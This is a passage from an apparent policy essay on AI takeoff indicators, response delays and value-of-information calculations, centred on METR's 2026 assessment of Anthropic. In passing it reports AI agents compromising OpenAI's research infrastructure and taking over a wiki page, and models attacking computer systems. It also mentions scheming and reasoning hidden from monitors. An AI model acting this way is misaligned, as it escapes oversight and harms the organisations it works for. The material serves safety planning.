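| Price of renting chips | Falls as before while AI keeps improving | Keeps rising although supply grows as usual | Days or weeks |
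| AI company revenue | Grows steadily while most chips serve customers | Growth speeds up at several companies, or slows because they move chips to research | One to four months, and longer for unreleased models |
| Remote Labor Index | Levels off because the same kinds of project keep failing | Nears 100 per cent in almost every field within a year | Weeks after a model's release |
| Use by businesses and employees | Spreads and deepens over years | Daily use jumps in many industries within months | Months to years after AI can do the work |
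| Companies reporting an effect on profit | Rises gradually as companies reorganise | Jumps even at companies that have changed little else | A year or more |
| Productivity and output | Growth rises by about a point over several years | Growth rises by several points within a year | Probably after a fast takeoff is over |
| Wages and unemployment | Change gradually, one occupation at a time | Worsen across many office jobs at once | Probably among the last to move |

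Low readings in the last four rows can't rule out a fast takeoff, because the readings would also be low just before one. High readings would be more informative, but they would come only after the takeoff had happened, too late for a planner to prepare for it.

### Which figures should guide sociotechnical work

Measures of AI use can guide sociotechnical work, even though they are poor gauges of takeoff. The most useful measure is daily use by industry and occupation. If daily use tripled among hospital staff, regulators would need more people who understood hospitals, however fast AI research was moving. That increase would not be visible in a national average. Similarly, a quarter of all businesses use AI, but the share in computing and publishing is 60 per cent.

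The Remote Labor Index's results for each field could give an earlier warning. When AI starts to complete most projects in a field acceptably but few firms there use it, officials have some time to settle who is liable for mistakes and who checks the work. To protect incomes, officials should give more weight to pay and hiring among people new to the occupations most exposed to AI than to the national unemployment rate, which was falling in November. Total output and AI revenue deserve little weight, because neither shows who is using AI or who is being harmed.

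Institutions inside AI companies deserve attention even when adoption elsewhere is low, because OpenAI's research staff already rely on agents far more heavily than people in almost any other workplace. The effort put into work on whistleblowers, outside evaluators and the right to stop a launch should depend on adoption inside these companies, not in the economy as a whole.

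## How quickly can people, money and institutions change course?

An early sign of takeoff is useful only if planners still have time to act on it. A company can move computing power between uses within days. Two specialist research teams recently took about a year to change direction, and training new experts or passing a broad law takes several years. If a fast takeoff came in 2027, most of the useful response would have to come from people and chips already devoted to the right problems or closely related ones.

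### Six delays between a change and a response

After AI progress changes, someone has to measure the change and publish the result. Decision-makers have to believe it and choose a response. Then people, money or chips have to move, and the new work has to produce something useful. Acting on the signal helps only if all six steps are finished before it is too late for the work to help.

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides dates for the first two delays. The faster trend began around October 2025. METR's staff started work at the company about ten months later, in August 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, so the public learned of the acceleration about 13 months after it began. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic had by then made about 26 months of progress at the earlier pace.

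The ten months before METR arrived were by far the longest part of this delay. Some of the wait was unavoidable, because it takes several new models to distinguish a steeper trend from a single jump. But even a judgement about particular models was slow to reach the public. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and published that view 16 weeks later. Brinsa argues that once models help to build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

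People take longer to believe a result when most of the evidence is secret. Within a month of METR's report, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounted for less than half of the speed-up, whereas METR had guessed 80 per cent. A foundation that read both could reasonably decide to wait for more evidence. Companies may also fail to publish a signal at all. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

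The delays are much shorter when one organisation both discovers a problem and controls the resource. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI could act without an outside assessment or anyone else's agreement, and evidence of a break-in is easier to believe than evidence that a trend has changed.

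### Where freed computing power goes

Computing power is the easiest resource to move because chips don't need retraining. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the next week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

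Most of the freed capacity went to other models rather than sitting idle, and nothing in OpenAI's figures suggests that safety research gained from it. Between 20 July and 6 August, by contrast, OpenAI had used most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments to test safety and security improvements. Restricting one model frees chips, but someone still has to decide to use them for safety work. A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) would encourage companies, if automated AI research became too risky, to move chips and talent either to customers and new applications or to research on safety and resilience.

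*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by reallocating compute. In its example, a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute for capability research cuts that share to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The company would publish a breakdown of its compute use about every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. Regular reports would also shorten the first two delays, at least for this indicator.

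Companies have a growing incentive to resist. Tadepalli uses a model of research by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means the computing power used for research. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, then by the formula each extra chip for experiments would be about 3.5 times as valuable to the company. Giving chips to safety would then sacrifice more progress than it does today. A company might find it easier to commit to reserving a share of its chips for safety before takeoff than during it.

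### How much compute safety research gets

About 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety, according to the company's figures. Doubling that would cut the share for other research from 94 to 88 per cent, which would slow that research by only about 3 per cent on Greenblatt's formula. If safety research follows the same formula, it would go about 37 per cent faster without extra staff. The gain would be smaller if safety researchers didn't have enough good experiments ready to run.

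Outsiders can't yet confirm the 6 per cent figure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that the company dropped the check midway. Anthropic has since said that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like this one.

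The share also depends on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. A company could therefore report research on making models follow instructions more reliably as safety work when they would count it as capability work. They think extra auditing could limit the error in a company's figures to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter for confirming a cut from 66 to 20 per cent. But it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, so the figures might not show whether that share had doubled or collapsed.

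### Teams that changed direction

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had largely moved away from its old aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another is that the team has to investigate why models have misbehaved, such as when they attacked real computer systems.

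The announcement came near the end of the change, since the team's priorities had already been shifting for a year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took about as long to make a similar change. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how that team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well.

Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). It used to concentrate on evaluating existing models, but by May 2026 its first priority was to understand whether and how future models would scheme, because tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Faster progress can therefore be a reason to work on nearer problems or on more distant ones, depending on what a team already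 does well.

All three groups moved between related kinds of technical work, so they could keep using most of their skills. An interpretability researcher who investigates an incident, for example, is still trying to find out what was happening inside the model. The same researcher would probably need longer to become useful to a regulator, but these cases are little evidence of how long.

Even a team that doesn't have to move needs months to get results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company paid to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the project's completion to 6 October, seven and a half months after the company set the goal and almost three months before the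 target date. This was a favourable case, because the company already had a technical approach in mind and a clear test of success.

### New people and new grants

The field has few people to move. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent workers did technical AI safety work and about 500 did non-technical work, including governance. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Moving 50 people from technical to non-technical work would shrink the technical workforce by about 8 per cent and expand the non-technical one by 10 per cent. A technical workforce that doubles every three years grows by about 26 per cent a year, so hiring at that rate would add few people during a takeoff lasting only a few months.

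Training can be quick for people who already have most of the skills. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, lasts about three months, although its graduates still need a job and a project. A doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more, so a student who starts in 2027 will probably graduate in 2032 at the earliest. Capability staff at AI companies, who already know the models and tools, may be the fastest large source of technical safety researchers. Their employers could reassign them within weeks if they were willing to give up some progress on capabilities.

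Funders can move money faster than they can expand the pool of people to fund. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) asked for proposals for technical safety research and planned to give out about $40 million over the next five months. Applicants could start with a 300-word proposal. But grantees may still have to recruit staff, rent computing power and design experiments before they learn anything.

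Existing commitments slow a funder down further. Suppose a foundation makes only two-year grants, with evenly spaced end dates. It can redirect a quarter of its budget within six months and half within a year without breaking a promise. A foundation that expects to change its mind could keep some money uncommitted or give shorter grants, though researchers are less likely to leave a secure job for a six-month post.

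### Laws take longer, with some exceptions

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If there are no further delays, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

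The amendment took only about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. It also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply in December. Legislators can evidently act within about a year when a rule is narrow or when they are removing burdens. Broad sets of duties that companies need years to prepare for are much harder to agree on.

California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety practices, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. However, the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. Anthropic supported the recent state transparency laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. Even a law that passes quickly may therefore address a problem that has already changed.

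Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, and the new Congress then has two years. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature. Without it, a bill would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Hearings could start within weeks and produce useful information long before any law does.

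### Comparing the delays with the time left

Suppose decision-makers took two months after METR's report to believe it and choose a response, then acted on 1 January 2027. The table estimates when different responses would first become useful, based on the cases above and judgements about how long similar work would take.

| Response | Time to move or prepare | Further time until results | First useful results |
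|---|---|---|---|
| Give more chips to safety experiments that are ready to run | About a week | One to three months | February to April 2027 |
| Move an existing team to a neighbouring technical problem | A few weeks to a year | 6 to 18 months | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Fund new technical projects | About five months | 6 to 18 months | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Recruit and train newcomers through a fellowship | About six months | 6 to 18 months | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
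| Pass a narrow state law | About a year | Little, if companies comply | Early 2028 |
| Train specialists through doctorates | More than five years | Little, if the thesis is useful | 2032 or later |
| Pass a broad law like the AI Act | Six years or more | Months or years of enforcement | 2033 or later |

Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive between July and December 2027. If they are right and takeoff then lasts only a few months, moving computing power is the only response in the table that would clearly take effect in time. An existing team might also change course in time if it started immediately. If takeoff lasts ten years, every response in the table could matter, including the doctorates.

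Nobody knows how much time is left, so a response that might arrive too late can still be worth starting. Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On those odds, a project that needs a year still has a two-in-three chance of finishing first, so its expected benefit is about two thirds of what it would be if it were sure to finish in time. That could easily justify starting it.

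Organisations can also run some of the steps at the same time. A funder can interview candidates while it is still examining the evidence, and a safety team can design experiments before it has the chips to run them. They lose a few weeks of preparation if the evidence turns out to be wrong, but waiting for certainty could delay them by a year.

Governments or companies could instead gain time by slowing AI development. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the world should have this option so that social institutions and alignment research can keep up, and says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a pause can make up for late preparation elsewhere only if preparation for the pause itself starts early.

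### What a switch costs

People who change fields lose some of their expertise, abandon unfinished projects and may damage their credibility. Whether a move is worthwhile depends on how long they have to make up for these losses.

Suppose someone's present work is worth one unit a month. Other work would be worth 1.5 units a month, but only after six months of learning in which the person produces nothing. The move would also waste a half-finished project worth three units. If *T* is the number of months left, switching is better when

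1.5 × (*T* − 6) − 3 > *T*

This is true only if more than 24 months are left. With 12 months left, the new work would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much per month as the old work. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence of a fast takeoff doesn't always favour switching. A fast takeoff may make the new work more valuable, but it also leaves less time to make up for the work lost by moving. People with highly specialised skills may therefore do most good by staying in their field and choosing a more urgent problem within it, as the two interpretability teams did.

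A team that drops a long-term project may also have to restart it later. If takeoff turned out to be slow, a full understanding of neural networks might become valuable again, and Anthropic would have to rebuild the work it had dropped. Anthropic has reduced this risk by continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise. Returning to an old field is also easier if a few people have kept using its data and tools and stayed in touch with their contacts.

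Changing course can also damage credibility, which is hard to restore. The Digital Omnibus took effect less than a week before the EU's original August 2026 deadline. Companies that had paid to prepare for that deadline gained little over those that had waited, so some may wait longer next time. If funders cancel grants whenever a forecast changes, good applicants will ask for longer guarantees or go elsewhere. A campaigner who tells legislators that only months remain may struggle to get another hearing if nothing happens. These risks favour a few well-supported changes over frequent small corrections.

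### Can AI labour make switching cheaper?

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. If so, a company could move thousands of automated researchers from one field to the other by changing their instructions. In the example above, if AI help cut the learning period from six months to one, switching would be worthwhile with more than 9 months left, instead of more than 24.

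An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 provides some support for this. The company gave nine Claude agents an open-ended AI safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. According to The Next Web, the agents closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. If all nine ran continuously, they finished in less than four days.

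The comparison favours the agents, because two people working a normal week would have spent only about a tenth as many hours on the problem. It is stronger evidence that a company can quickly put a lot of labour on a safety problem than that each agent outperforms a person. The task also had a numerical score, which much safety work lacks, including deciding how much risk the public should accept, persuading legislators or finding out why a hospital ignored a warning. AI labour therefore makes it easiest to move effort into technical problems with measurable answers. A company could do more of that work because it is easy to expand, even if the institutions around it need the effort more.

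People also have to check the results, because the assurances of the AI doing the safety research would be of little use if it might be misaligned. If each result takes an expert a day to check, twenty experts can check twenty results a day, however many the agents produce. OpenAI warns that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

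Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel describes the hope that AIs will work out a solution during the takeoff. That could cut the last of the six delays from months to days, but only if people could tell a real solution from a convincing false one. Methods for checking AI's safety research, and people who know how to use them, therefore need to be ready before companies hand most of that research to AI.

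## How much is it worth to watch the indicators?

Watching an indicator is useful only if some reading of it would change what a planner does. The value of information is how much seeing a signal first improves the expected outcome of a decision. In the invented example below, a fairly reliable signal of takeoff speed makes safety work about a fifth more valuable, but delays and switching costs can cancel the whole gain. The real forecasts of 2026 changed most after METR reported on data from inside Anthropic. Anthropic had privately reached a similar estimate in August, and seeing it then would probably have been worth far more to planners than the work of collecting it.

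### An invented example

A planner assigns a probability of 0.3 to a fast takeoff and must choose between two ways of dividing safety effort. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| Division of effort | Payoff if takeoff is fast | Payoff if takeoff is slow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly technical | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Mostly sociotechnical | 2 | 8 | 6.2 |

The expected payoff weights each result by its probability, so for mostly technical work it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Without further evidence, the planner should choose mostly sociotechnical work. The two choices are equally good when

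10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1/3. The planner's 0.3 is only just below this switch point, so even modest evidence could change the choice.

Now suppose an indicator sets off an alarm in 80 per cent of fast takeoffs and a false alarm in 20 per cent of slow ones. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
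| Takeoff is slow | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Probability of a fast takeoff after this reading | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63 | 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10 |

After an alarm, the probability of a fast takeoff is well above one third, so the planner should switch to mostly technical work. If there is no alarm, the planner should carry on as before. The expected payoff is then

0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.56 × 8 = 7.56

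The signal is therefore worth 7.56 − 6.2 = 1.36. A perfect signal, with no missed or false alarms, would be worth 2.4.

So far we have assumed that the planner can switch instantly and without loss. Suppose instead that technical work started after the alarm has a payoff of only 5 in a fast takeoff, because people need time to believe the alarm and change projects. After an alarm, switching contributes 0.24 × 5 + 0.14 × 4 = 1.76 to the expected payoff, and staying contributes 0.24 × 2 + 0.14 × 8 = 1.60. The signal is as accurate as before, but the delay reduces its value by almost nine tenths, to 0.16.

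If each switch also loses 1 unit, the expected loss is 0.38, because the planner switches in the 38 per cent of cases with an alarm. This is more than the 0.16 that switching gains, so the planner should ignore the alarm, and the signal is worth nothing.

Preparation can restore the value of watching the indicator. If the planner could remove both the delay and the switching cost for 0.3 units, for example by designing experiments and lining up staff in advance, the gain would be 1.36 − 0.3 = 1.06. Preparing is worthwhile even though the planner spends the 0.3 whether or not there is ever an alarm. Without the indicator, the planner would never have a reason to use the preparation, so it would be wasted.

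A planner who can't prepare might do better by starting with mostly technical work and moving to sociotechnical work if there is no alarm. If sociotechnical work could start late in a slow takeoff without any loss, this plan's expected payoff would be 7.56 minus the switching cost in the 62 per cent of cases with no alarm, or 6.94. That is 0.74 more than the payoff with no signal. However, some sociotechnical work, such as passing a broad law, takes years. If the late start cut the payoff in a slow takeoff from 8 to 7, the gain would fall to 0.18.

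### Why the same signal is worthless to some people

The signal is worth most to people who are close to the switch point. If the planner had started with a probability of 0.1 for a fast takeoff, an alarm would have raised it to 0.31. That is still below one third, so the planner would do the same thing with or without an alarm, and the signal would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing to someone who started at 0.8, because without an alarm the probability would still be 0.5, which is above one third. For someone who started at 0.6, the signal would be worth 0.32.

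A signal can therefore be very informative and still have no value for a particular decision. At a starting probability of 0.1, the alarm triples the planner's estimate without changing the plan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. Other researchers measure how much a signal changes people's beliefs. This is easier because it doesn't require quantifying the payoffs, but it can make an indicator look useful when nobody would act on it.

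So a sceptic who did nothing after METR's report wasn't necessarily being stubborn. Suppose the sceptic put the probability of a fast takeoff at 5 per cent and considered METR's finding four times as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one, like the alarm in the example. The probability would rise to 17 per cent, too little to justify switching. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 46 per cent. Two reports based on the same company's data would not be independent.

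The definition's "if someone used it optimally" is a big assumption. People can miss a signal, distrust it or overreact to it, so the calculated value is the most a real organisation could expect to gain.

### One group's forecasts through 2026

The AI Futures Project is a useful test case because it publishes dated forecasts, explains why it changes them, and has moved them in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the expected date of full coding automation by about three to five years from the group's previous model. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's report later contradicted this expectation.

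In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared real events with their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. That figure averaged the results by category. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. One coding benchmark was well behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent.

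The next forecasts concern the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast in 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's task horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. A good part of the April change therefore came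 from a new judgement about the horizon required.

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They put real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They had added two ways of forecasting the automated coder, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding, and for Kokotajlo all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. They also changed their model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which lowered their forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. A planner watching only the published probabilities would have seen the takeoff forecast change without any news about AI.

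METR's report in November had a much larger effect. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028.

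From METR's estimates they inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4 per cent. When a reading is so unlikely under a model, either the model or the reading may be wrong. Suppose METR would report such an acceleration in 80 per cent of cases where it was real and 10 per cent of cases where it wasn't. Starting from 4 per cent, the report would raise the probability that the acceleration was real to only 25 per cent.

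Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, although they couldn't establish why. For one of their new forecasts, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. This is reasonable if they trust those estimates more than their old model, but it gives little weight to the possibility that the estimates were wrong, even though METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3x.

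The grading exercise had also obscured the most important measure, AI's contribution to the pace of research. On average across all the measures in August, AI progress was slower than in *AI 2027*. By November, AI's contribution to the pace of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Its authors had graded this contribution separately in February and found it behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. An average over benchmarks, revenue and company valuations can be informative about overall AI progress but still miss an early feedback loop.

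### Who else changed their minds

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers for a podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Some forecasters had changed their views earlier, based on public evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes only a modest change of view after the first two models beat expectations, because some models will always improve by an unusually large amount. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again, which strengthened the case for a larger change. This is a sensible way to use noisy data, since a single high reading may be chance but several in a row are hard to explain without a faster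 trend.

Large expert panels changed their forecasts much less. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared answers from June 2026 with those from 2025. On a scale of how important AI will be, 74 per cent of participants had moved by no more than one point. But the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Most experts expected a majority of the panel to agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050.

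The panel can't have ignored METR's report, because it answered before the report came out. But it had already seen many AI results arrive earlier than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

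Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, someone who had read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. This is some reason to take companies' statements about their own research more seriously, although most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The biggest forecasting errors were on mathematics and coding, where developers can easily train and test models, and those errors are little evidence about what happens once AI reaches human level.

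Others think that forecasters reacted too strongly in November. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them.

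Tadepalli questions the staff polls behind the largest estimates of uplift. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its computing power for experiments, to losing frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI has asked its researchers about such trade-offs, and they estimated that the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that frontier AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

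The two figures have different baselines. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so 1.3 leaves out the help researchers were getting from it. Still, asking people what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they feel, because they have to compare AI with something they value.

Tadepalli also thinks people update more readily towards fast progress than away from it. The example provides a test for this, because the probability after each reading, weighted by how likely that reading is, must average out to the starting probability: 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.3. So anyone who would expect a faster takeoff after a report of doubled progress should expect at least a slightly slower one after a report of steady progress. Google DeepMind's October report found no significant acceleration, so a forecaster whose estimates moved only in November should be able to explain why the October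 report didn't change them.

### What earlier access would have been worth

Anthropic privately estimated in August that its progress had already sped up by a factor of just under two, as Brinsa describes. The AI Futures Project published its nearly unchanged forecasts on 16 August and saw METR's conclusions 81 days later, on 5 November. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, it made as much progress in those 81 days as it would previously have made in more than five months.

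In the worked example, a prompt response to the signal is worth 1.36 units and a late one 0.16, so earlier access could add at most 1.20. To estimate roughly what getting the signal 81 days earlier is worth, suppose each month of delay reduces the payoff of technical work in a fast takeoff by half a unit. The earlier signal would then save about 1.3 units in the 24 per cent of cases where takeoff is fast and there is an alarm. Averaged over all cases, that is 0.32 units, or about 5 per cent of the 6.2 units the planner could expect without a signal.

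METR's assessment took about half a person-year, roughly 0.05 per cent of the yearly labour of the estimated 1,100 or so people working on AI safety in 2025. Even if the invented numbers made the benefit fifty times too large, earlier access would have been worth METR's time.

Besides METR's time, the work took time from Anthropic's staff, who had to give interviews and prepare data. If publishing the figures sped up a rival, the harm could be much greater than the loss of half a year of somebody's work. That risk is a reason to show sensitive data to a few outsiders who can publish a conclusion, but a weak reason to withhold the conclusion, because a single number for the pace of progress reveals very little about how a company achieved it.

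It is less certain that forecasters would have believed the number in August. They already had some public evidence of a large effect. Anthropic's staff had reported a roughly fourfold speed-up in April, but Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was that AI made coding twice as fast, partly because he thought employees probably exaggerate. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold. Mowshowitz asks why people needed METR in order to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them.

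A good answer is that companies have more reason to exaggerate than METR does. Cotra points out that days before METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That might well excite investors. METR added some new evidence, but it probably contributed more by making the existing evidence believable. Regular access for trusted evaluators would therefore be worth more than earlier announcements by the companies, because it would shorten both the wait for data and the argument over whether to believe it.

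### Disagreements that data may not settle

As CSET warned, new data may not bring together experts who start from different assumptions about AI research. The data can even push them apart. Suppose two people each give a fast takeoff a probability of 0.3. One thinks an alarm is four times as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. The other thinks it is equally likely before either, since companies would use more AI in both cases. After an alarm, the first person's probability rises to 0.63 and the second's stays at 0.3, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

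METR's report had some of this effect, because it was much stronger evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating all AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

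In an earlier version of the post, Davidson uses the report to reassess each link. The first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate gain in capability brought a lot of extra labour. Davidson's view of the second changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments or larger training runs could still become serious later. The third looks slightly stronger because progress had become easier for reasons other than extra effort, such as new uses of reinforcement learning.

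Sceptics have to update somewhat unless they doubt that Anthropic's progress sped up at all. If they accept that it did but doubt that AI provided the extra labour, they must explain the speedup another way, for example by concluding that research effort produces more progress than anyone thought. If that were true, a feedback loop would also be stronger once AI did take over the work. Tadepalli expects that faster growth in computing power for experiments mattered roughly as much as AI's help, which leaves less to explain and allows a smaller update.

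METR's data is even less informative about fields outside AI research. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in other fields, because AI companies can't generate the data they would need from those fields and would have to collect it. METR measured progress at an AI company, so its report should not change the mind of anyone who expects a bottleneck in medicine, law or engineering. A planner who cares about those fields would need a different indicator, such as whether better AI researchers soon lead to better results on tasks that nobody trained the models to do.

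CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, but it still recommends collecting better indicators and starting to prepare now. In the worked example, these recommendations support each other because an imperfect alarm is valuable only to a planner who has prepared. An unprepared planner would respond too late and give up too much in doing so.

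### Finding questions that would change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for choosing indicators. It is more systematic than watching whatever is easy to count, as people often do. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to a final outcome, with an estimate of how much each event would change the outcome's probability.

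McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, then named events that might happen by certain years and would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, to exclude dramatic events that would almost certainly never happen. A team then turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

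The method scores a question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove. *CruxBench*, a more recent test of question-writing by AI, sets out one version of the mathematics. For an outcome with probability *p*, uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

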